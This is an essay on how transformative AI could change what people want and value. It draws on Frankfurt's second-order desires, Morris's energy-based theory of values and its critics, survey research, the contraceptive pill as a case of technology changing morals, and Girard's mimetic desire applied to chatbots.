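# How Transformative AI Might Change What People Want and Value

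## Desires, preferences and values, and what it is for them to change

At the end of *Sapiens*, his history of the human species, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that scientists may soon be able to engineer human desires. He says people should therefore ask "What do we want to want?" before they ask what they want to become. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* quotes the passage and describes three ways Harari thinks deliberate design could replace natural selection: biological engineering, joining bodies to machines, and building intelligent beings with no organic parts. He thinks these changes could eventually lead to a "singularity", a time when the concepts that now give human lives their meaning have become irrelevant.

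Harari's book appeared in English in 2014, when nobody could hold a long conversation with a machine. His question is more practical now. Software talks with people every day, advises them and keeps them company, so their desires could change without gene editing or implanted chips. And if machines come to do most work better than people do, people may lose some of their reasons for wanting many things they now want, such as a skill or a career. None of this proves that values will change, or that a change would be bad. Later generations have often been glad of past changes in values.

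People who study the future have tended to overlook changes in values. The philosopher John Danaher observes in *Axiological Futurism* that work on climate change and AI risk usually starts from an attachment to certain human values and holds them more or less fixed while technology changes.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as, roughly, future AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most later writers start from this definition, which he gave in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns effects, so a system could meet it without being conscious or resembling a human mind.

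Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended, partly because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy put the chance of AI on that scale by 2036 at 10% or more, which Muehlhauser granted was very contentious. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear, for instance, what would make a change in welfare, wealth or power "radical". This vagueness probably matters little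 for questions about values, because changes much smaller than the industrial revolution can alter what people care about.

No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, but in mathematics AI has begun to settle questions that no one had been able to answer. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, using 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The claimed result is that the equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. In November five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI's proof of one part of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle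 physics is mathematically sound; the other part remains open, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. Results in research are more mixed. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set nine leading systems to work on 15 open scientific problems, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, Inc. Russia reports, though one of the nine systems judged the papers. Persuasion bears more directly on values than mathematics or research does, and measuring it requires experiments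 on people.

### Wanting, preferring and valuing

Everyday English uses "want" for several things that need separate names. A desire is a state that moves a person toward something, whether or not the person approves of it. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it can exist with hardly any desire behind it: someone may prefer the dentist on Tuesday to the dentist on Friday and want neither. A value is something a person holds to be worth caring about across many situations, and by which the person can judge particular desires. Honesty is a value for someone who cares about it at work and at home and who thinks worse of an urge to lie. (The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised widely used questionnaires for measuring values in roughly this sense.)

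People want some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else. Philosophers call the first kind of desire final and the second instrumental. The desire for a bus ticket is almost purely instrumental. Most desires are mixed. For example, a person may cook both because they enjoy it and because they need dinner. People are often unsure which things they would still want if those things stopped being useful.

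Harari's question is about desires about other desires. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called these second-order desires and thought that humans appear to be the only animals that have them. His first example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The doctor wants to have the craving but not to act on it, and he may take care that he never can. Usually, though, a person who wants to have a desire also wants it to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this stronger kind a second-order volition, and he held that a creature without any is not a person in the sense that matters to us, however well it reasons.

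Frankfurt illustrated the point with three addicts who have the same bodily condition and the same irresistible craving. An unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. A willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may scheme cleverly to get the drug but never asks himself whether he wants to want it.

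Frankfurt's willing addict is an awkward case for anyone worried about machines that shape desires. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately caused the addiction. He concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who each flick a separate switch for the same light are each fully responsible for its going on. So for Frankfurt, a desire can be the addict's own even if it has an outside origin. Lecture notes from Pomona College raise a worry about whether it matters how a person's desires and their approval of those desires came to match, for example through an upbringing outside their control. A machine that could give someone a new desire might also be able to make that person content to have it. That person would pass Frankfurt's test, which depends only on whether the desire and the approval agree.

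Wanting to want something is also not the same as valuing it. Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and for no moral reason. For example, a teenager may want to like jazz because an older cousin does, and this second-order desire could fade within months.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, has written to three old friends every month for decades. She stops, and within a year she spends most evenings talking to a chatbot. A neighbour would see one change of habit, but it could have quite different explanations.

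Perhaps only Ruth's options have changed. She enjoys writing letters for its own sake, but she has always enjoyed quick back-and-forth talk more. Her friends go to bed early, so writing a letter used to be her best option at ten at night. Now she can talk to the chatbot. She ranks the two activities as she did twenty years ago, and would have chosen the chatbot then if it had existed.

Ruth may instead have changed her beliefs. Suppose she wrote to please her friends, but a remark at a funeral convinced her that they find her letters a chore to answer. She stops out of the same kindness that kept her writing, and spends her empty evenings with the chatbot. Her belief may well be false. If a friend rang to say how much she missed the letters, Ruth would start again that week, which is good evidence that her values haven't changed.

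She may instead have found a new means to an old end. In this version, Ruth never cared about letters for themselves. She wrote them to keep loneliness away, and the chatbot does that with less effort. Some of her desires have changed, since she now looks forward to the chatbot and no longer to the post, but both desires are instrumental and serve the same end. If a sister moved in next door and dropped by most nights, Ruth would give up the chatbot too. A new means is often also a new option, so this case overlaps with the one in which only her options changed. The two cases differ in whether letters ever mattered to her for themselves.

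Finally, Ruth may have acquired a new final value or lost an old one. This is the only version in which a value has changed in the strict sense. She used to care how her friends were getting on, for their sake. Now she values talking with the chatbot for its own sake, and when she hears that one of the three friends is ill, she doesn't want to write. She would still turn to the chatbot even if her mistaken beliefs were corrected and she had lively company and free evenings.

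One version can also turn into another. John Stuart Mill noticed that people who first want money for what it buys can end up wanting it for itself, and something similar could happen to Ruth over a few winters without her ever deciding on it. Her second-order desires are a separate matter. She might dislike her new habit but fail to break it, be delighted with it, or never have thought about it.

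Counting letters sent or hours spent with a chatbot cannot distinguish the four versions, because they differ in what Ruth would do if her options, beliefs or company were different. Someone who wants to show that AI has changed people's values therefore has to vary those things, or at least ask about them. The versions in which Ruth's values stay the same may still be harmful, since her friends get no letters in those either.

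Another kind of change fits none of the four neatly. Ruth might insist that she values friendship as much as ever, and count the chatbot as a friend. Danaher points out that people can stay committed to an abstract value such as justice or friendship while their concrete idea of it shifts, as when they come to think that justice requires progressive taxation. Whether Ruth has kept her old value or replaced it under the same name depends partly on how much of the old idea has to survive, and her friends might disagree with her about that.

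### How a set of values changes

A society also has values, meaning those that most of its members hold and its institutions promote. Danaher calls this set of values an axiology. It contains a list of what is good and bad, a view of whose good counts, an ordering of all these (including which goods people want for their own sake and which as a means to something else), and an attitude toward them, such as that people should produce as much of a good as possible or protect it. Danaher argues that an axiology can change in three ways and proposes a method for anticipating these changes.

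People's values can change when they start or stop regarding something as good or bad. For example, as religion lost influence over moral life in industrial societies, many people stopped regarding sex before marriage as bad.

Changes in values can widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count. The abolition of slavery widened it, while the rise of fascism and nationalism shows that it can also shrink. Danaher notes that later generations usually regard a wider circle as progress, but that the trend is not guaranteed to continue. Philosophers already disagree about whether including artificial beings would be further progress. Joanna Bryson emphatically rejects the idea, while David Gunkel is more open to it.

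A change in values can also reorder what people already value. Danaher allows that both abolition and votes for women could count either as a widening of the moral circle or as a new ranking of those already inside it. The second reading seems better for votes for women. Few of the men who opposed them thought that women's suffering didn't matter at all, but they ranked women below men, and it was this ranking that changed.

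A historian faces the same difficulty as Ruth's neighbour, since a practice can die out because circumstances or beliefs changed, even if values did not. Mathematics offers a case we can watch now. For most of its history, when a hard theorem was proved, some people understood the proof, so mathematicians seldom had to say whether they cared more about knowing that the theorem was true or about understanding why. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof did so by checking that its version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step, corresponded to the right problem. Mint reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages written in ordinary mathematical prose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London in late October, many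 criticised AI companies for issuing papers that are almost impenetrable to human readers. Earlier that month, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the paper published with it, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a real solution.

The Straits Times reports that some mathematicians are excited by all this and others fear that it will weaken human understanding and effort. So far it is a change in options, as in the version of Ruth's story where her ranking stayed the same. Knowing that a theorem is true used to come with knowing why. Mathematicians can now have the first without the second, and they are finding out how they rank the two. It would become a change of values if students grew up content to know that a theorem is true without knowing why.

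## How earlier technologies changed what people valued

It will take a generation or more to find out whether students of mathematics stop caring why a theorem is true. Some older technologies have already had that long to affect people's values. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris offers a bold theory of their effects, tracing the largest differences between ancient and modern values to how people get their energy.

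Morris starts with something he saw on a dig in Greece in 1982. An old villager rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Where Morris came from, people would have thought the villager selfish, while the villager seemed to find the question simple-minded. Morris wants to explain both reactions.

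### Energy, social order and attitudes

In Morris's theory, the way people capture energy limits how they can organise a society, and each kind of organisation works best when its members hold certain values. Societies with those values grow richer and raise bigger armies, so they conquer their neighbours or their neighbours copy them. After many generations, almost everyone who lives from the same source of energy has similar values. This can happen without anyone adopting a value because it is useful, and most people hold their values sincerely.

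Morris sorts societies into foragers, who gather wild plants and hunt, farmers, and users of fossil fuels. The table sets out the attitudes he considers typical of each, with figures from a LessWrong review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. (A person needs about 8.5 megajoules of food a day to stay alive.)

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | about 20 megajoules | 20 to 150 megajoules | roughly 500 megajoules in rich countries |
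| Political rank | reject it | accept it | mostly reject it |
| Unequal wealth | reject it | accept it | accept some of it |
| Men ranked above women | accept some of it | accept it strongly | mostly reject it |
| Violence | tolerate it | tolerate it less | tolerate very little |
| Share of people who die by violence | perhaps 10% | perhaps 5% | 0.7% today |

The forager figures are the least reliable. Ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and modern foragers may not be typical because they live in places farmers didn't want.

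Foragers move around, so they cannot accumulate many possessions, and they can get away from a bully by camping elsewhere. When one man tries to dominate a band, the others usually form what Morris calls a "coalition of losers" against him.

Farmers have to stay put, and they produce more when they divide up the work and coordinate it on a large scale, which favours hierarchy. Families with enough land preferred to work it, so rulers who wanted a pyramid built could not always hire enough workers and often used violence to force people to work. Morris gives several reasons for the subjection of women: ploughing and irrigation reward upper-body strength, farming women had more children than foraging women, and men with land to leave wanted to be sure that their heirs were their own. Peasants mostly shared these values, and when they rebelled, they usually wanted a better king rather than none.

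Coal and oil changed which ways of organizing society worked best. Factories attracted millions of free workers with better pay, and those workers could buy factory goods, which slaves rarely could. Office work didn't require physical strength, and women began having fewer children. Countries that wasted the abilities of women or the poor fell behind those that used them. Unequal pay remained useful because it drew people to the jobs where they were most productive, and Morris thinks this is why modern people tolerate more wealth inequality than foragers did.

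Morris's theory leaves people little say in what they come to value. Harari asked what people want to want, but Morris thinks the real question is "what are we going to want, whether we want it or not?"

### Morris's critics

Four respondents answer Morris in the same book, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard challenges him most forcefully. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes "positive values", which a society holds, from "real moral values", which it ought to hold. An account of why farmers accepted slavery explains a positive value but doesn't show that slavery was ever acceptable. In an earlier lecture, *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), Korsgaard argued that evolutionary accounts of morality give too little weight to people's capacity to do something because they think they ought to. A farmer who used this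 capacity might wonder whether he should free his slaves, and learning that slave-owning societies tend to win wars would not settle the question for him.

Morris replies that the distinction is meaningless. According to the LessWrong review, he distinguishes only between the values that humans have by nature and the forms these take in a particular society. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, shows that this reply leads Morris to suggest that the Taliban's values are wrong only in being out of date. Morris also argues that John Rawls's test of justice, which asks what social order people would accept if they didn't know their own place in it, would favour hierarchy in a farming society. Ranalli answers that Morris confuses which society is likely to win with which society a person would wish to belong to. Ancient Rome lasted for centuries, but its slaves had little reason to want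 to belong to it.

Korsgaard makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but it doesn't refute Morris's historical account. He could be wrong about what makes a value good and still be right about why people came to hold it. Other critics dispute the historical account itself.

The classicist Richard Seaford points out that classical Athens doesn't fit Morris's ideal type of a farming society, and he thinks Morris cannot dismiss it as a minor exception. The historian Jonathan Spence finds Morris's account bland and says it gives no sense of what living in any of these societies was like. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies and that the only issue is how much simplification a problem requires. Pitetti (2017), in a review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, sides with the critics and thinks Morris's ideal types hide more than they reveal.

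Morris says that trading cities such as Athens and Venice showed modern values early because trade brought them extra energy. Ranalli offers a simpler explanation, that a city of merchants gives individuals room for ambition and needs laws accountable to its citizens, regardless of its energy use. The LessWrong review similarly suggests reading Morris's "energy" as the institutions that people need in order to use so much of it. This seems right, since Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country and is still a hereditary monarchy.

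Ranalli also disputes Morris's claim that farming societies needed slavery, since many did without it. He adds that herding peoples, whom Morris leaves out, repeatedly took power over farmers, so a single society could contain a warlike upper class and a more peaceful peasantry with different values. Values can also change material conditions. Ranalli thinks the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment helped bring about industry.

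One of Morris's stories shows how hard it is to tell a change of values from a change of circumstances. He and a companion went to Kenya as graduate students, determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants. They couldn't manage alone, so they hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this as evidence that "each age gets the thought it needs". Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same age and the same world economy, and that the trip only made visible an inequality Morris had already been living with. The students may have valued equality as much as before but found it harder to practise in Kenya.

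### Wealth and values in surveys

Surveys offer a better test, because they put the same questions to many people in many countries. In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people who grow up safe and prosperous take both for granted and care more about freedom and self-expression. In six West European countries, he asked people to pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He later called those who picked order and prices materialists, and those who picked say in government and free speech post-materialists. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal in size among people who had grown up after the Second World War.

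Critics have pointed out that people tend to choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are rising, which need not mean that their values have changed. But old and young people faced the same prices when Inglehart surveyed them, so prices alone can't explain the gap between them. Later surveys found that the young people of 1970 did not become materialists as they aged, so age alone can't explain it either. Their childhoods seem to have had a lasting effect on their values, as Inglehart expected.

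The pattern also appears between countries. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), says that one of the two main factors on which nations' values differ correlates strongly with wealth, and that when a nation's wealth jumps unusually, so does this factor. The timing makes it more likely that wealth causes some of the change. But Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies in 2000, with about three quarters of the world's population, and found that history mattered too. Economic development went with more tolerant and less traditional values, but countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past kept distinctive values even as they grew richer.

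Values around the world moved apart between 1981 and 2022, even as more countries industrialised, which suggests that material conditions alone don't determine what people value. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found this in a 2024 study of survey data from 76 countries. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, but being neighbours became a steadily better predictor of having similar values, as values converged within regions.

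Morris could reply that 40 years is very short compared with his 20,000, and that countries may be changing in the same direction at different speeds. That is possible, but it makes his theory hard to test within a lifetime. The surveys support a weaker claim, that wealth shifts values in a fairly predictable direction and that religion, history and neighbouring countries can slow or redirect the shift.

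### How one technology changes values: the case of the pill

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways in which technology can change what people believe to be good or right. Technology can affect people's decisions by changing their options and what they must give up to choose each one. It can affect their relationships by making new ones possible, altering what people expect of each other, and shifting power between them. It can also change their perceptions. The paper takes no position on whether the moral truth itself can change.

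Contraception is Danaher and Sætra's main example of a technology that changed values by making a choice less risky. Sex outside marriage used to carry a high risk of pregnancy, which was one reason most societies condemned it. According to some analyses, effective contraception cut the yearly risk from over 85% to under 5%. More people could then have sex outside marriage without an unwanted pregnancy, and over time many came to think there was nothing wrong with it. They note that in countries where religious authorities still condemn sex outside marriage, most people ignore those authorities in daily life.

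The contraceptive pill can illustrate the other mechanisms too, though Danaher and Sætra do not use it that way. It expanded women's options by giving them a method they could use well before sex and without a man's cooperation. This also shifted power, since a woman no longer had to rely on a man's care or honesty to avoid pregnancy. The pill is a weaker example of technology creating new relationships, because it did not help people meet, but it made it easier for couples to live together for years without planning to marry or have children.

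Some changes in expectations were less welcome. Danaher and Sætra observe that when a technology makes something possible, people lose an excuse for not doing it. Before mobile phones, nobody had to explain why they couldn't be reached on a walk. Once a woman could take the pill, others could blame her for an unplanned pregnancy, and a man could leave contraception to her. Such effects are hard to determine even afterwards. Some researchers think washing machines freed women for careers, while others think people began to expect cleaner clothes and women did more washing.

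The pill also made having a baby seem more like a decision than it had when pregnancy was hard to prevent and a baby could seem like fate. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts help determine what effect a technology has. One of its examples is "reproductive autonomy". A woman who had this concept could see the pill as something she had a right to, not only as a convenience.

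Changes in one value can then spread to others. Danaher and Sætra report an argument by the economist Marina Adshade that contraception eventually reduced the shame of having a child outside marriage. As the taboo on sex outside marriage faded, more unmarried people had sex, and some used no contraception or had it fail. More children were born to unmarried parents, and people got used to it. According to *Future value change* (Hopster 2022), chastity has lost much or all of its once great moral weight across the Western world, as has birth outside marriage in England.

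Not all of this was a change of values in the strict sense. People who had avoided sex before marriage only for fear of pregnancy could start having it without changing their values. Parents who valued chastity only because it kept their daughters from poverty could stop valuing it without caring any less about them. But many people had valued chastity for its own sake, often for religious reasons, and their grandchildren mostly do not. The pill doesn't fully explain this change, since religion's influence on morality was also declining in the same decades. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Steinert and colleagues, examines four historical episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a noteworthy part, and also finds that several mechanisms were involved.

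The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks more generally that technologies "mediate" between people and the world by helping to shape what people notice and what they think they must decide. His best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan shows the foetus as a separate being and measures signs of its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the back of its neck. The foetus thus becomes a possible patient, and its parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The picture doesn't settle what they should think. People who already believed that a foetus deserves protection probably felt surer after seeing a scan, while others came to see the foetus as something doctors could treat or, if it was badly ill, prevent from being born.

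Shannon Vallor, another philosopher of technology, argues that people learn virtues such as patience and care for others largely by practising them, so a machine that takes over the practice may weaken those virtues. A son who has a robot nurse his father might still say that he values care, but slowly become worse at it.

### What carries over to AI

All six mechanisms could work through AI. Danaher and Sætra name AI and robots as new partners for relationships, which the pill never was. Danaher has argued that these relationships could have the same kind of value as relationships with people. But Sætra thinks love between a human and a robot would be deficient, because it would rest on power, convenience and control rather than mutual respect. Sætra also expects an effect on perception. People who spend much of their time with robots may begin to think of humans as robot-like and treat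 any departure from machine-like rationality as a fault to correct.

Morris's theory is harder to apply to AI, though Danaher has adapted it by replacing sources of energy with kinds of intelligence. In Morris's account, values spread because societies with different values compete over many generations. Farming began independently in many places, so there were many societies to select from. Industry spread from one part of Europe in a few hundred years, and AI is spreading much faster. If AI changes values within a few decades, it will probably do so by changing people's options, relationships and perceptions, before competition between societies has had time to select among the resulting values.

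Morris argues that industrial societies became more equal partly because those that wasted people's talents fell behind. If AI supplied most of the talent, a country could neglect its people without losing much. People who had come to value equality for its own sake might still defend it, but economic competition would no longer favor more equal societies.

The biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI can respond to what a person says. An ultrasound scan shows much the same picture whatever the parent believes. A printed book can contain an argument but can't answer a reader's objections. A chatbot can ask what someone thinks, answer their particular doubts and try another approach if the first one fails. When the pill was new, doctors, priests, feminists and magazine writers argued about it in public, and a woman who was unsure could compare their arguments. Today,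 someone who is unsure whether an AI companion is good for them can ask the companion, and its answer may influence what they decide.

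## Desires copied from others, and machines as the ones copied

A woman unsure about the pill could also look at what her friends were doing. René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary scholar, thought people copy most of their desires from one another. He called such desires mimetic, from the Greek word for imitation. If he was right, a machine that people admire and consult could change what they want without arguing with them.

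### A person, a model and an object

In Girard's theory, a person wants an object because someone else, the model, has it or wants it. The person also hopes that getting it will bring some quality the model seems to have, such as confidence. People tend to explain a desire by describing its object, however. Anna might say she wants to be a surgeon because surgery is interesting and pays well, but Girard would ask whom she looks up to. The theory doesn't cover basic needs. As Luke Burgis points out in *Wanting*, a popular book about Girard, someone dying of thirst doesn't need a model to want water.

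Girard first stated his theory after studying the novels of Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Proust and Dostoevsky, according to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *René Girard and Mimetic Theory*. Cervantes's Don Quixote becomes a knight because he has read about Amadis of Gaul, the hero of a romance. He will never meet Amadis, so the two cannot compete for anything. Girard called this external mediation because the model lives outside the imitator's world.

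In internal mediation, the person whose desire is copied is close enough to become a rival. The widower in Dostoevsky's *The Eternal Husband* insists on taking his dead wife's former lover to meet the girl he hopes to marry. He needs the other man to find her desirable, even at the risk of losing her to him.

Rivalry then strengthens the desire on both sides. A model who notices that someone else wants what he has takes this as a sign of its worth and holds on to it harder. The imitator takes his resistance as a further sign. Burgis gives the example of a room of toddlers who all start fighting over a fire truck they had ignored until one child picked it up. Adults do this less openly. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Wanting*, recalls that people at Apple took their idea of a good life from their coworkers and competed, without meaning to, with ever fancier hobbies and toys. He adds that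 such cycles are common among peers, while a celebrity doesn't feel like a threat. Girard thought that whole communities could fall into rivalry, and that they had often restored peace by blaming a single victim, the scapegoat.

### Burgis on the future of desire

Burgis doesn't think people should stop copying one another, and doubts that they could. When one firefighter runs into a burning building, it may become easier for the next to follow. But he worries about how many of people's desires are "thin", meaning fleeting and highly contagious. "Thick" desires build up over a lifetime and form a core part of who someone is. Publishers Weekly's review of *Wanting* gives wanting to retire as an example of a thin desire and wanting more time with one's family as a thick one.

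These labels conflate where a desire came from with how long it lasts. Someone can take up running because a friend runs and still love it thirty years later. The review's example is also less clear than it looks, since many people want to retire in order to spend time with their families, which makes the thin desire a means to the thick one.

In the last chapter of *Wanting*, Burgis takes up Harari's question about what people want to want and contrasts two ways desires might change in the future. Engineering desire means deciding what people should want and then working out how to make them want it. Technology companies do this when they choose what to show their users, and authoritarian governments have tried it in re-education camps. Transforming desire is slower and happens through relationships, as people come to care more about what others need and less about getting what they themselves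 want.

Burgis links engineering desire and transforming desire to different ways of thinking, in a passage that in/congruent's *Transforming Desire* (2023) reproduces. Engineering desire goes with "calculating thought", which looks for the best route to a goal and seldom asks whether the goal is worth reaching. He blames technology for the dominance of this kind of thinking, which he describes as "humans imitating machines". A monk told him that young men entering the monastery now bring stacks of books to the chapel when they pray, because they assume that without input there can be no output. Transforming desire goes with "meditative thought". Someone thinking this way responds to a surprise by asking what the new situation is and what lies behind it, instead of immediately looking for a solution. Burgis believes that calculation can only fit new experiences into a person's existing ideas,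 while slow reflection can produce new ideas.

Burgis's advice shows that the two can overlap. He suggests training with a disciplined friend, because a promise to turn up leads to eating better, which leads to getting up earlier, and so on until the discipline becomes one's own. This is a calculated plan to change one's desires through a relationship. It seems harmless because the person chose both the goal and the friend. A chatbot is harder to classify, because it could ask the patient questions that Burgis recommends, but a company would have designed it to ask them, and the user might not know why.

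### The case for AI as a model

Freund (2024), in *The age of the algorithmic society*, treats AI as Girard's model, the one being copied, and the people who follow its recommendations as the imitators. He thinks personal choice becomes harder to distinguish from manipulation as people rely more on these recommendations. He expects the effect to grow if developers build artificial general intelligence, because it would understand human desires so well.

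According to this argument, people copy the desires of those they admire. Huge numbers of people now ask the same few chatbots what to do, and some come to admire them. The chatbots suggest desires they learned from human writing, so people who have never met end up copying the same source.

There is some experimental evidence that people copy each other's desires. In *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder*, Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues (2016) showed 39 adults short videos of everyday objects such as food, toys and tools. In some videos a person whose face stayed out of view acted on the object, and in others nobody did. When participants rated how much they would like to have each object, they gave slightly higher ratings to those someone had acted on, by about 0.08 of the typical spread in their ratings. The effect was the same size in the 20 participants with autism as in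 the others, though the researchers had expected it to be weaker. The effect may be smaller for objects in general, because the researchers had picked the ones that produced the largest effects in an earlier experiment.

Opinions can also influence what people value, and they are closer to what a chatbot offers. Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, scanned the brains of 28 adults who learned what two "expert" reviewers thought of pieces of music. Agreement with the experts produced activity in a region that also responds when people receive something they value.

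Other psychologists study goal contagion, in which people take up a goal after seeing someone else pursue it. Pooled results from 4,751 participants show a small average effect, which may be only half as large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Many of these experiments also use goals that the participants probably already had. In *When your goals inspire my goals* (Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues, 2020), students read about another student who wanted to earn money, which might strengthen their own desire for money but could hardly create it.

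Whether people copy ends or only means matters for the argument. If Anna sees a colleague enjoying a new café and goes there herself, she may only have learned where to get good coffee. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews two explanations of imitation that involve no new ends. People may copy movements automatically, or they may copy to bond with the person they are copying. He thinks neither explains every case. In Albert Bandura's experiments, for example, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, though there was no obvious social reward for doing so. Rigoli suggests they had adopted the adult's goal of damaging the doll, but they may just have discovered that hitting a doll is fun.

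*Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment that comes closer to showing that people can acquire a new end. Giving children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer didn't improve their performance until they had watched other children receive the disc. They seem to have begun to want something they had been indifferent to. But they may have come to believe that the disc was useful for something else, which would be a new belief rather than a new end.

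Rigoli describes an experiment that tested whether rats wanted a signal for itself or only for the reward it predicted. Researchers taught rats that a light meant sugar water, then made the sugar water sickening. The rats kept pressing a lever to see the light, so they had come to want the light for itself. Rigoli notes that nobody has run this test on children who learned to value a signal by watching others receive rewards after it. A similar test would show whether Ruth, the retired teacher, had come to value her chatbot for its own sake.

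### Whether the theory explains too much

Girard claimed far more than these experiments can support. The Hannah Arendt Center (2024) reports that he believed novels are truthful and drew theories about real behaviour from them. He also explained the origins of religion and culture in the same way. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology calls his attempt to extend the theory to the Bible "ambitious – but contestable". Burgis also applies the theory to stock market swings, online pile-ons and how people form their identities.

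This theory is hard to refute because it can explain so many cases. Burgis says that most of our models, the people whose desires we copy, are hidden from us, so failing to find one doesn't count against the theory. A student who wants what her classmates want can be explained as copying them, and one who wants the opposite as reacting to her rivals. Burgis observes that students arrive at college with hundreds of different ambitions and leave competing for jobs in a handful of industries. He attributes this to imitation, but high pay, campus recruiting and student debt could also explain it.

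In Conversations with Tyler's *Luke Burgis on Mimetic Desire, Catholicism, and the Age of Social Contagion* (2026), Burgis himself warns against turning the idea into a theory of everything and losing sight of one's actual circumstances. He cites a saying that novelists who understand Girard are ruined, because they stop believing that they have any original ideas. He advises thinking about the theory less, which may help novelists but doesn't help anyone find out where the theory fails. It is still true that people often want a thing somewhat more because someone else wants it. The argument about AI needs only this much, provided that a machine can take the place of the other person.

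### Copying something that wants nothing

Eric Gans, a literary theorist who studied with Girard, doubts that it can. A chatbot can produce sentences that express longing or envy, but Gans thinks nothing inside it changes when it does. It has been exposed to desire only through texts and images. He argues that machines could compete with people only if programmers gave them an equivalent of mimetic desire and of the resentment that follows from it. He thinks this would be much harder than giving a robot something like pain to keep it away from hot surfaces, though he doesn't rule it out. If Gans is right about today's systems, chatbots have no desires for users to copy.

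*Desiring Machines* (Ryba and Goodhart, 2025), an edited collection, takes up the possibility that Gans leaves open. Its contributors ask whether a self-aware machine would also have mimetic desire, and discuss films such as *Ex Machina* and *Her* as well as philosophy and theology. A machine that did could be a rival to its users as well as a model, since it might want the same things they do.

Duncan Reyburn, in *What machines want*, agrees with Gans that machines want nothing, but thinks people will copy them anyway. In his view, people are so used to picking up desires from others that they see desires even where there are none, and they will do this more often as machines get better at simulating thought. He considers this a mistake that people can learn to avoid. He also thinks that any real rivalry is mainly among the people who build the machines, and that AI keeps advancing because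 they compete, not because it has a will of its own.

Girard's own examples support Reyburn here. Don Quixote copied Amadis of Gaul, who never existed and so never wanted anything. A model, in Girard's sense, needs only to seem to want something. Gans's objection does show that today's chatbots resemble Amadis more than the dead wife's lover, because a chatbot won't compete with its user for a fiancée. If copying a chatbot leads to rivalry, the rivals will be other users who took the same advice and now want the same flat or job.

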